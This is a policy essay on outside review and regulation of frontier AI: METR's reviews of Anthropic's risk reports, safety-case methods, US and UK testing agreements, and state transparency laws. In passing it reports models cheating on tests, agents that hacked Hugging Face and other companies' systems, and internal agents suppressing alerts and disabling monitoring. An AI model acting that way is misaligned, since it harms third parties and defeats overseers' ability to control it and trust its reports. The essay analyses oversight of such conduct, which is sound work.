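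They got no practice at deciding whether a model should be released, because the public was already using all the models. Whether their skill would transfer to a job where a reviewer's decisions have legal force is a separate question.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out in August 2026 without an outside review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, could have demanded one but had not.

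METR later reviewed two sections of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and based it only on the company's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more private data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

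Members of the public also read the 186-page August report, and they needed no special access to dispute its claims. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) went through the numbered claims one at a time and disputed several. For example, Anthropic had claimed that even if its models had an unknown, pervasive fault, its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. thezvi replied that a fault that had escaped every test would probably escape the safeguards as well. thezvi also credited Anthropic with revealing alarming information it could have withheld.

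But the public can inspect only what the company releases. METR's November review was part of a larger study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping competitors. In the March review, the redacted material had made little difference to METR's conclusions. If more of the important evidence is about how companies build AI, outsiders will increasingly have to trust reviewers' conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them.

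Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Until recently, Anthropic could also veto METR's reviews. It let METR publish the damaging May review, and had already allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. For the November work, METR reports that Anthropic could only redact, and that METR could disclose when it had done so.

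Gyges mainly asks whether METR could restrain Anthropic, and it plainly could not. That inability matters less for assurance capacity, because a reviewer who cannot stop a company can still learn to find its mistakes. But social ties could affect this learning too, if they make reviewers slower to suspect a friend's work.

A company that writes its own safety case can change the standard it has to meet. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that could stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, but a reviewer who checks only whether the safety case meets its stated objective would miss it.

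Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has published an argument of this kind, the scheming inability case that Barrett and colleagues reviewed. OpenAI completed a similar list of assumptions when METR evaluated GPT-5, and it took part with Anthropic, Google and Meta in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote both of those assessments, however, and developers who only answer a reviewer's questions get less practice at making their own arguments.

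### The objection from safety engineering

People could also be practising the wrong method. Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their long use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history supports AI safety cases only if they use those industries' methods, and that much of the work so far does not.

Feakins and colleagues take one of their examples from the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. For kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, Goemans and colleagues support the claim of acceptable risk with three pieces of evidence: a monitoring programme, a plan for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim, and they seem to be right. The missing argument would have to show that the company could notice an attack and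 respond before it did serious harm. Goemans and colleagues themselves say the case could fail if the company did not respond in time, and add that companies have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

Feakins and colleagues also question which harms count. Some AI researchers consider only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, whereas safety engineers start with anything that could cause harm, then assess how likely and severe that harm is. If a developer knows that a model sometimes pursues the wrong goal, is that a hazard only if it could kill thousands? They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

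Goemans and colleagues had answered part of this in advance. They wrote that the wider safety case literature offers only a basic method, which does not necessarily suit frontier AI. They designed their template for release decisions and expected later safety cases to cover training too. Feakins and colleagues accept that some engineering methods, such as mathematical proofs about software, will probably struggle with systems this complex. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how many of the existing methods AI can do without, and less about whether it needs new ones.

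Anthropic's reports give some support to both. After the pilot, the company changed how it trains models, so a report about finished models can still influence the design of later ones. But when its tests stopped being informative, it had to base an important claim on 16 employees' opinions of a finished model. METR suggested that Anthropic also track measures such as spending on AI research and the efficiency of its algorithms over time. This is close to what Feakins and colleagues want, because a company can collect such evidence throughout development, before it has to justify a release.

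## The case for government testing agreements

Under a testing agreement, government officials can start testing a model before its release. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's first reports, the public was already using the models. Testing also gives officials experience that nobody can get from reading a published safety case. Supporters think a country can build much of its reviewer skill this way, without a law that forces developers to cooperate.

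### How an agreement works

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre within NIST, does the testing. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure what the model can do and not just how often it refuses. CAISI's testers can work in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government join them through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also cover joint research and testing after release.

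The company learns at least some of what the testers find and may change the model in response, but everyone else learns much less. NIST's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators.

A testing agreement does not let the government block a release. If the testers find that a model can help a novice break into a water plant's control system, they can warn the company and other officials, but the company decides what to do.

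American officials have also used other powers. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to pull two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The department cited cybersecurity. Some weeks later, officials urged OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. They had eased both restrictions by 9 July. Fortune (2026) observes that officials have shown they will use export controls when a company declines to cooperate voluntarily.

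This makes the agreements weaker evidence against the compulsion premise. Five developers had signed by May 2026, before the government pulled Anthropic's models, so that episode cannot explain why they joined, though it may now be one reason they stay.

### What officials can learn

The best argument for testing agreements is that some officials know things a developer can't find out. The company in the water-plant example built its simulated plant from public information. An official with a security clearance may know which control systems real plants run, which weaknesses their operators haven't fixed, and how foreign hackers have broken in in the past. The official could use that knowledge to build a far more realistic test.

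Officials also get practice testing models before release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models. Testing several companies' models should teach officials which of their methods work on only one company's. METR's reviews of risk reports, by contrast, all concerned Anthropic, so CAISI's testers have had a better chance to learn transferable skills, at least for running tests.

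A developer may also be more open with a tester who cannot block a release, because that tester is less of a threat. Such a tester depends on the company's goodwill, whereas a regulator who can refuse a release can demand the chat logs from a failed test. But the regulator's power also gives the company a reason to produce as few damaging logs as possible. Nobody has shown which arrangement reveals more, and the answer probably differs between companies.

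Finally, agreements are quick. CAISI's three new agreements needed no vote in Congress, and its testers could build on experience they already had.

### The American programme

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements under the Biden administration, giving NIST access to their major new models before and after release. In July 2025 the Trump administration pledged to work with companies to vet their models for national security risks. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the administration's priorities. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) links the timing to officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had just unveiled.

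Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out roughly these steps:

1. Several agencies develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and set a threshold. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
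2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms protect the company's information.
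4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and have no duty to publish them.

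The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer for the model. The 30-day limit still restricts what testers can do. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The main weakness of the water-plant test was that a real attacker could work with the model for two months, and a trial that long would fit into 90 days but not 30. Reading a safety case is easier to speed up. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took four person-months, which four full-time reviewers could do in a month.

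The order also gives the central decision to people other than CAISI's testers. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, while NIST's director has only a consulting role. CAISI's experience will help the new process only if the NSA draws on it.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework for testing AI models, just after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability, which leaves out most other ways a model could cause harm. A White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House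 also did not disclose when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Its framework for testing AI models was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

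CAISI has had trouble keeping its leaders. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job in addition to his own. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has $10 million a year. Two former officials told Burke that the administration had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politicians alter or mute its findings, though others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

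### The British institute and the access dispute

The British government set up AISI after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Like CAISSI, it tests models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse, but it has much more money. Burke puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI's is roughly $80 million a year. If each tester cost $400,000 a year, including computing, and neither body spent money on anything else, CAISSI could afford 25 testers and AISI 200.

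AISI gets its models from many of the same companies as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both bodies to test the company's models and assess their safeguards. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google and xAI also agreed to submit models to both.

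In September 2026, it became clear that AISI's access also depended on the US government. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises the story, which Politico first reported. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". It was the second time within a month that AISI had gone without a new Anthropic model.

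The companies had launched the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. AISI's staff could still test them, like anyone else with access. But they would have missed the chance to find a problem in time for the developer to fix it before release, and ordinary customers don't get a version with the safeguards removed.

The restriction seems to have been short-lived. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

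A third party interrupted this arrangement after the companies had cooperated for years, whereas the usual worry about voluntary agreements is that the companies themselves will stop cooperating. AISI would have kept its staff and methods through a longer interruption, but its testers would have fallen behind on the newest models, where they most need practice.

A British mandate would have given the companies a reason to resist the American request, since they could have lost the right to sell in Britain. But a developer headquartered in San Francisco would have had to choose between the two governments, and might have delayed its British release rather than resist.

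### Measuring a model and judging an argument

Even if government testers did their job perfectly and established that 14 per cent of untrained people who use the unprotected model can break into a realistic plant within a day, someone would still have to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

That depends on numbers the test does not supply. Suppose that 1,000 such people a year would try, and that the company's filters stop 95 per cent of them. The expected number of break-ins is then

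1,000 × 0.05 × 0.14 = 7 a year.

If the filters stop 99.9 per cent, the figure falls to 0.14 a year, or about one break-in every seven years. The measured capability is the same in both cases. Whoever decides on the release must judge how well the filters would hold up against persistent attackers, whether 1,000 is a sensible guess, which other attackers the developer overlooked, and how many break-ins a country should accept. A safety case would set out the developer's answers to these questions, and a reviewer would have to decide whether they form a coherent argument.

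Government testers mostly practise measurement. Chris Fall, who was CAISI's director in May, described the work as "measurement science". The June order contains one formal judgement about a model, which is whether its hacking ability crosses a threshold. It has no later step at which an official decides whether the release would be safe enough. Microsoft's agreements go a little further by including tests of safeguards, which could supply the 95 per cent figure in the example, but somebody would still have to combine that figure with the other evidence to judge whether the model is safe enough.

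The export-control decisions are a partial exception. When the Commerce Department pulled two models from the market, its officials made a consequential release decision and may well have learnt from it. But outsiders can't tell what argument they weighed, what evidence would have changed their minds, or why they later relented.

METR's experience suggests that testers can go on to judge safety arguments. Its staff had spent years running tests before they reviewed Anthropic's reports, and their own evidence that Opus 4.6 cheated gave them a reason to doubt the company's alignment tests. But they also had to decide whether the evidence supported each claim, which running more tests would not have taught them to do.

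AISI is better placed than CAISSI in this respect because its researchers have also written safety case sketches. It could combine that work with its testing without a new law. A developer that already submits a model for testing could include a draft safety case, and the testers could say which parts of the argument their results support. Buhl and colleagues have already asked developers to share their safety cases with governments. AISI would still have no power to stop a release, but its officials would practise judging a whole safety case instead of one part of it.

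### What secrecy costs

Governments have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A realistic exercise in breaking into a water plant is also instructions for attackers. If developers know the questions, they can train a model to do badly on them, or to refuse only those questions. Companies will also share more if their competitors can't read the results.

The drawback is that fewer people can learn from the tests or correct them. The faults in Anthropic's employee survey are now public, so other developers can avoid them. If a classified benchmark has an equally basic fault, only people with the right clearance can find it, and a foreign institute could make the same mistake a year later. Even the developers whose models are tested may not learn enough to improve their own tests.

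According to Burke, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Burke contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the data and make it public, so an engineer at any car company can study the crashes.

Some of the centre's work still reaches outsiders. On 28 October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's work with the centre. Researchers can learn from a benchmark without seeing the government's results, but they don't learn how officials interpreted a surprising score on an unreleased model, or whether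 the developer acted on it.

Staff departures also do more harm when so little is on the public record. If a tester leaves CAISI, a successor can read the classified files but can't consult many others who have tried the same methods. The files are also a security risk, since the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models and cyber threats gathered in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

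Much of the secrecy seems avoidable. Without revealing any test questions, a government could publish how many models it tested, what kinds of error it found in its own methods, and how often a developer changed a model as a result. It could also publish the August framework, since companies that were not in the White House meetings need to know the rules to take part.

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

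Secrecy matters more when nobody independent checks the work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. No qualified outsider can catch an error. If the threshold is too high, for instance, a dangerous model would escape the extra scrutiny, and the agency that set the threshold would also be the one to judge that nothing was wrong.

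Under the order, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for the benchmarks, and the director must consult officials elsewhere in government. But these departments and officials all belong to the same administration, and consultation doesn't oblige anyone to look for mistakes.

Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the defence department. Because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since nobody outside the process can currently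 tell why one company gets early access to a powerful model and another doesn't.

Besides catching errors, the first proposal would have several institutions learn to assess frontier models, so one resignation or budget cut would do less damage to assurance capacity. However, the centres would not be fully independent, because the defence department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work. They would also do the assessments privately, which would leave most researchers no better informed. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment takes time, and the agencies have only 30 days.

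### Microsoft's case for compulsory testing

In December 2026, seven months after signing agreements with the American and British testers, Microsoft argued that voluntary testing was no longer enough. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for a law requiring government testing before release for models at the "true frontier". Microsoft's reasons are similar to those for voluntary agreements. The most advanced models may have new abilities with poorly understood risks, and governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack.

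Microsoft also wants officials to be able to respond to test results by asking for more information, then requiring further tests, safeguards or limits on how a company deploys a model. In the most serious cases, they could restrict access to resources such as computing power. They could also halt a release under the law, which Microsoft wants by mid-2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*.

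Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained in July that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which made it hard for businesses to plan. The government had just used export controls against one developer and pressured another. A testing law could therefore be a relief to companies as well as a burden, because they would know in advance what officials could ask for and on what grounds.

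Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses the company of double standards and says its push for rules looks like an attempt to hold back smaller rivals. The second criticism does not fit compulsory testing well, since Microsoft would require it only for the few most advanced models, which small companies seldom build. It may fit other parts of the plan better, such as wider duties on AI companies to check who their customers are.

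Microsoft's change of position is some evidence for the compulsion premise, because the company has taken part in the voluntary system, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Microsoft argues that decisions of this importance should rest on law, which could be true even if every developer cooperated. It does not argue that developers have refused to let officials test their models, and its own agreements suggest the opposite.

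The proposal would fill one of the gaps in the present programmes by requiring officials to turn test scores into defensible decisions about whether a release could go ahead and under which safeguards. This work would take far more people than CAISSI's $10 million can pay for, so Microsoft asks governments to invest in expertise and secure facilities. It says governments could build on methods that companies and other testers have already developed, while keeping authority over the requirements.

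Developers would benefit less from Microsoft's proposal. Its central duty would require them to submit a model for testing, but not to argue that the model is safe enough. Legislators could change this by also requiring a written argument, which would turn the proposal into a safety case mandate for the few companies at the frontier.

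## The case for transparency-report laws

Microsoft wants a testing law by mid-2027. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws for frontier developers, but these rely on disclosure instead of government tests. Developers report on the risks of their models, much of this reporting is public, and no official has to approve a release.

### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states followed it closely, so New York's law gives a good idea of all three. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

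- Publish a safety framework that describes in detail how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides on releases. It has to follow this framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
- Publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
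- Send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
- Report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it has to justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

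The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and checks:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
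| Who receives the internal-risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |

California's penalty clause is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. For New York, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the 15-day deadline, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the start date. For Illinois, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties and audit dates, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the reporting duties. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table.

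### What a safety case would add

Suppose the company in the water-plant example releases its model in New York. It could report that none of its volunteers broke into the simulated plant within eight hours. It would not have to explain why eight hours was long enough, or why the result made the model safe enough to release. No official could reject the report for a missing or poor explanation. The attorney general could act only if the company had misled people, violated its own framework or failed to publish what the law requires.

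The company might not have to mention the test. New York's definition of catastrophic risk is limited to single incidents that could cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that evade human control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A person who follows a chatbot's advice to break into a water plant arguably provides that oversight, so the attack would fall outside the definition.

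All three laws therefore lack both the argument that is central to a safety case and an authority that can act on it. Companies that sign Europe's Code of Practice at least commit to justifying their judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. California and New York also have no routine check by anyone outside the company. Illinois will have one from 2028, but it will be a compliance audit, which covers whether a developer did what it promised and not whether its model is safe.

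### Why disclosure might be enough

Legislators may not know enough yet to write anything stricter. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*: a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own methods and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what they can.

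When safety cases are voluntary, the companies most worth reading about may not write any. A transparency-report law solves this problem by requiring every large developer to publish a framework and a report on each new model. Anthropic would probably publish a good deal without the law, but its competitors might not. With documents from all of them, outsiders can make many of the comparisons between companies and years that mandatory safety cases would allow.

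Transparency-report laws should be less likely than government tests or approvals to give a model undue legitimacy. A hospital manager can't as easily mistake a company's own report for state approval of its model. Officials also don't decide whether the model is released, so they don't have to rely on immature methods, which Buhl and colleagues warned against.

The laws build only some of the skills needed for AI assurance. Staff at each company must repeatedly look for catastrophic hazards, assess them, write down the results, and describe how they review those results before a release. That is useful practice for people who would later write safety cases. But a summary can leave out the reasoning that connects the results to the release decision, and this reasoning was the weakness outside reviewers found most often in Anthropic's reports.

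### California's first year

One dispute under SB 53 began when a watchdog compared a company's promises with what it had published. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk.

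The Midas Project, a watchdog, then looked for the tiers. Nolan and Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that the group found none for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and accused OpenAI of at least three violations. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and described the older policy as the foundation of its approach. In February, a watchdog had also accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026).

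Whoever is right, the exercise shows that disclosure can let people outside the company, with no special access, check a specific promise against public documents. This is verification in the sense that Brundage and colleagues use the word, and it required only patience and attention to detail. The Midas Project did not need to judge whether Astra was safe, and having the tiers would not have settled that question.

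The law did much less when something went wrong. California concluded that the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models in July did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The public learnt of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

New York's law might well not have covered the hack either. Its list of critical safety incidents includes death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody died at Hugging Face, so a state would have had to rely on the deception category, and a company could have disputed whether it applied.

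A month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This supports starting with a weak law, since one incident exposed a gap and a company affected by the law proposed a way to fill it. However, the gap existed because the legislature had pictured a different kind of accident, and annual reports on that kind would not have revealed it.

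California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but apparently under laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta had served an investigative subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) describes a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds a claim of public nuisance. Neither article mentions SB 53, and the state does not appear to have fined anyone under it.

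OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the hack. But Boone reports that Bonta used some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that such disclosures can be used in a lawsuit.

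### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, which the law firm Davis Polk calls "an additional source of compliance risk". The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to make those promises vague. If the water-plant company promised to run a two-month trial before every release, it would break that promise by releasing a model after seven weeks. It would be hard to prove that the company had broken a promise to "conduct appropriate testing", which would also give a reviewer almost nothing to check.

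The fines are probably too small to have much effect. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them. A fine that small gives a company little reason to rewrite its policies to avoid it. Bonta's suit is a bigger threat, because he wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. But a state can bring that kind of suit over safety promises whether or not it has a transparency-report law. Without such a law, a cautious company would respond by publishing nothing, which is worse than publishing something vague.

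*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the best source of evidence on how companies have behaved. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. For each material change, Zhu recorded whether the commitment became stronger or weaker and whether the company disclosed the change in its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

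Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting these additions, readers could not have fully identified 64 per cent of the changes from the company's account. The account pointed to the general area of about half of those changes, leaving 30 per cent of all changes completely unmentioned. Readers could not have fully identified 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

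None of this shows that the law caused the weakening. Zhu compared revisions before and after SB 53 took effect:

| | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% | 72% |
| Changes not fully identified in the company's account | 60% | 67% |

The first figure fell slightly, but it should have risen if penalties had driven companies to retreat. The second figure worsened, even though companies now had a legal duty to justify material changes. However, the second figure is based on three revisions before the date and five after, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion. Companies also knew by September 2025 that the law was coming, so some of the earlier revisions may already have been a response to it.

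The study has other limits. Language models did much of the coding, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. A simple count also gives trivial and vital promises equal weight. And a weaker promise is not necessarily vaguer, since a company can replace a strict number with a lax one. The closest thing to direct evidence of vagueness is that companies repeatedly removed figures from their thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level as substantially accelerating AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later announced that it had "sharpened" its levels, but it had dropped the figure and compared progress only with "historical rates".

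Some companies also limit their legal exposure by writing a separate document for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main safety policy. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the main policy to this framework, and that its account of the revision did not connect the two. Anthropic's changelog lists four versions of the framework, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a similar document, and the dispute over its missing tiers is partly about how it relates to the policy that staff actually used.

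OpenAI's document counts against the prediction of vagueness, because it was written for the law and contains a promise precise enough for an outsider to check. This is the strongest support for the reply to the objection, since a promise that a state can enforce is more useful to a reader than a more ambitious one that a company can drop without consequence. But if OpenAI faces no consequences for the missing tiers, that advantage will be mostly theoretical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of such policies, notes that what counts as a violation of SB 53 is legally unclear, and no court has yet settled the question.

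New York's wording may help prevent vague disclosures. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, whereas New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a compliant document, and could argue that a phrase like "appropriate testing" is not a detailed description. Zhu proposes also requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This would be very little work for companies and would make it harder for them to drop a figure unnoticed.

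### Who reads the documents

Newspapers and watchdogs can read the public documents for free, but only officials see the confidential summaries of internal risk. In California, these go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there, so the office has at least one person who knows the subject. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

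New York is putting its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's staff are used to demanding documents from powerful companies, but not to judging tests of AI models. The office can charge large developers for its running costs, so it should depend less on the state budget than an ordinary agency does. It must review companies' incident reports but is not required to review the quarterly summaries, which it must protect from unauthorised access and may share with other agencies. Starting in 2028, it must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law.

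It is unclear how many people any of the three states will pay to read these documents, but they may not need many. If five developers each send four quarterly summaries and publish four release reports a year, one person could read all 40 documents at a week each. The earlier estimate for reviewing twenty safety cases was almost seven people, because those reviewers would have to test an argument rather than just read a summary. A single reader might spot a missing assessment or a sudden change of tone, but would be unlikely to find out whether the underlying test was any good.

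ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same complaint, that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and so has to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The allegations against OpenAI are a good example of this dependence.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that developers have only weak incentives to mislead officials because their reports leave a written record that people can use against them if the truth comes out. It also accepts that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. A written record is a good deterrent when accidents expose the truth, but assurance is meant to find problems before accidents happen.

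### What Illinois's audits would change

From January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification. The law also covers auditors' access and the publication of audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

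Auditors could do much of the close reading that transparency reports need, because they would have both the time and the access to compare a company's promises with its conduct. An auditor of OpenAI would presumably have asked for the risk tiers and, if the company had recorded them privately, could have confirmed that it had. An audit firm that worked for several developers would also see how each kept similar promises, which would give its reviewers useful experience.

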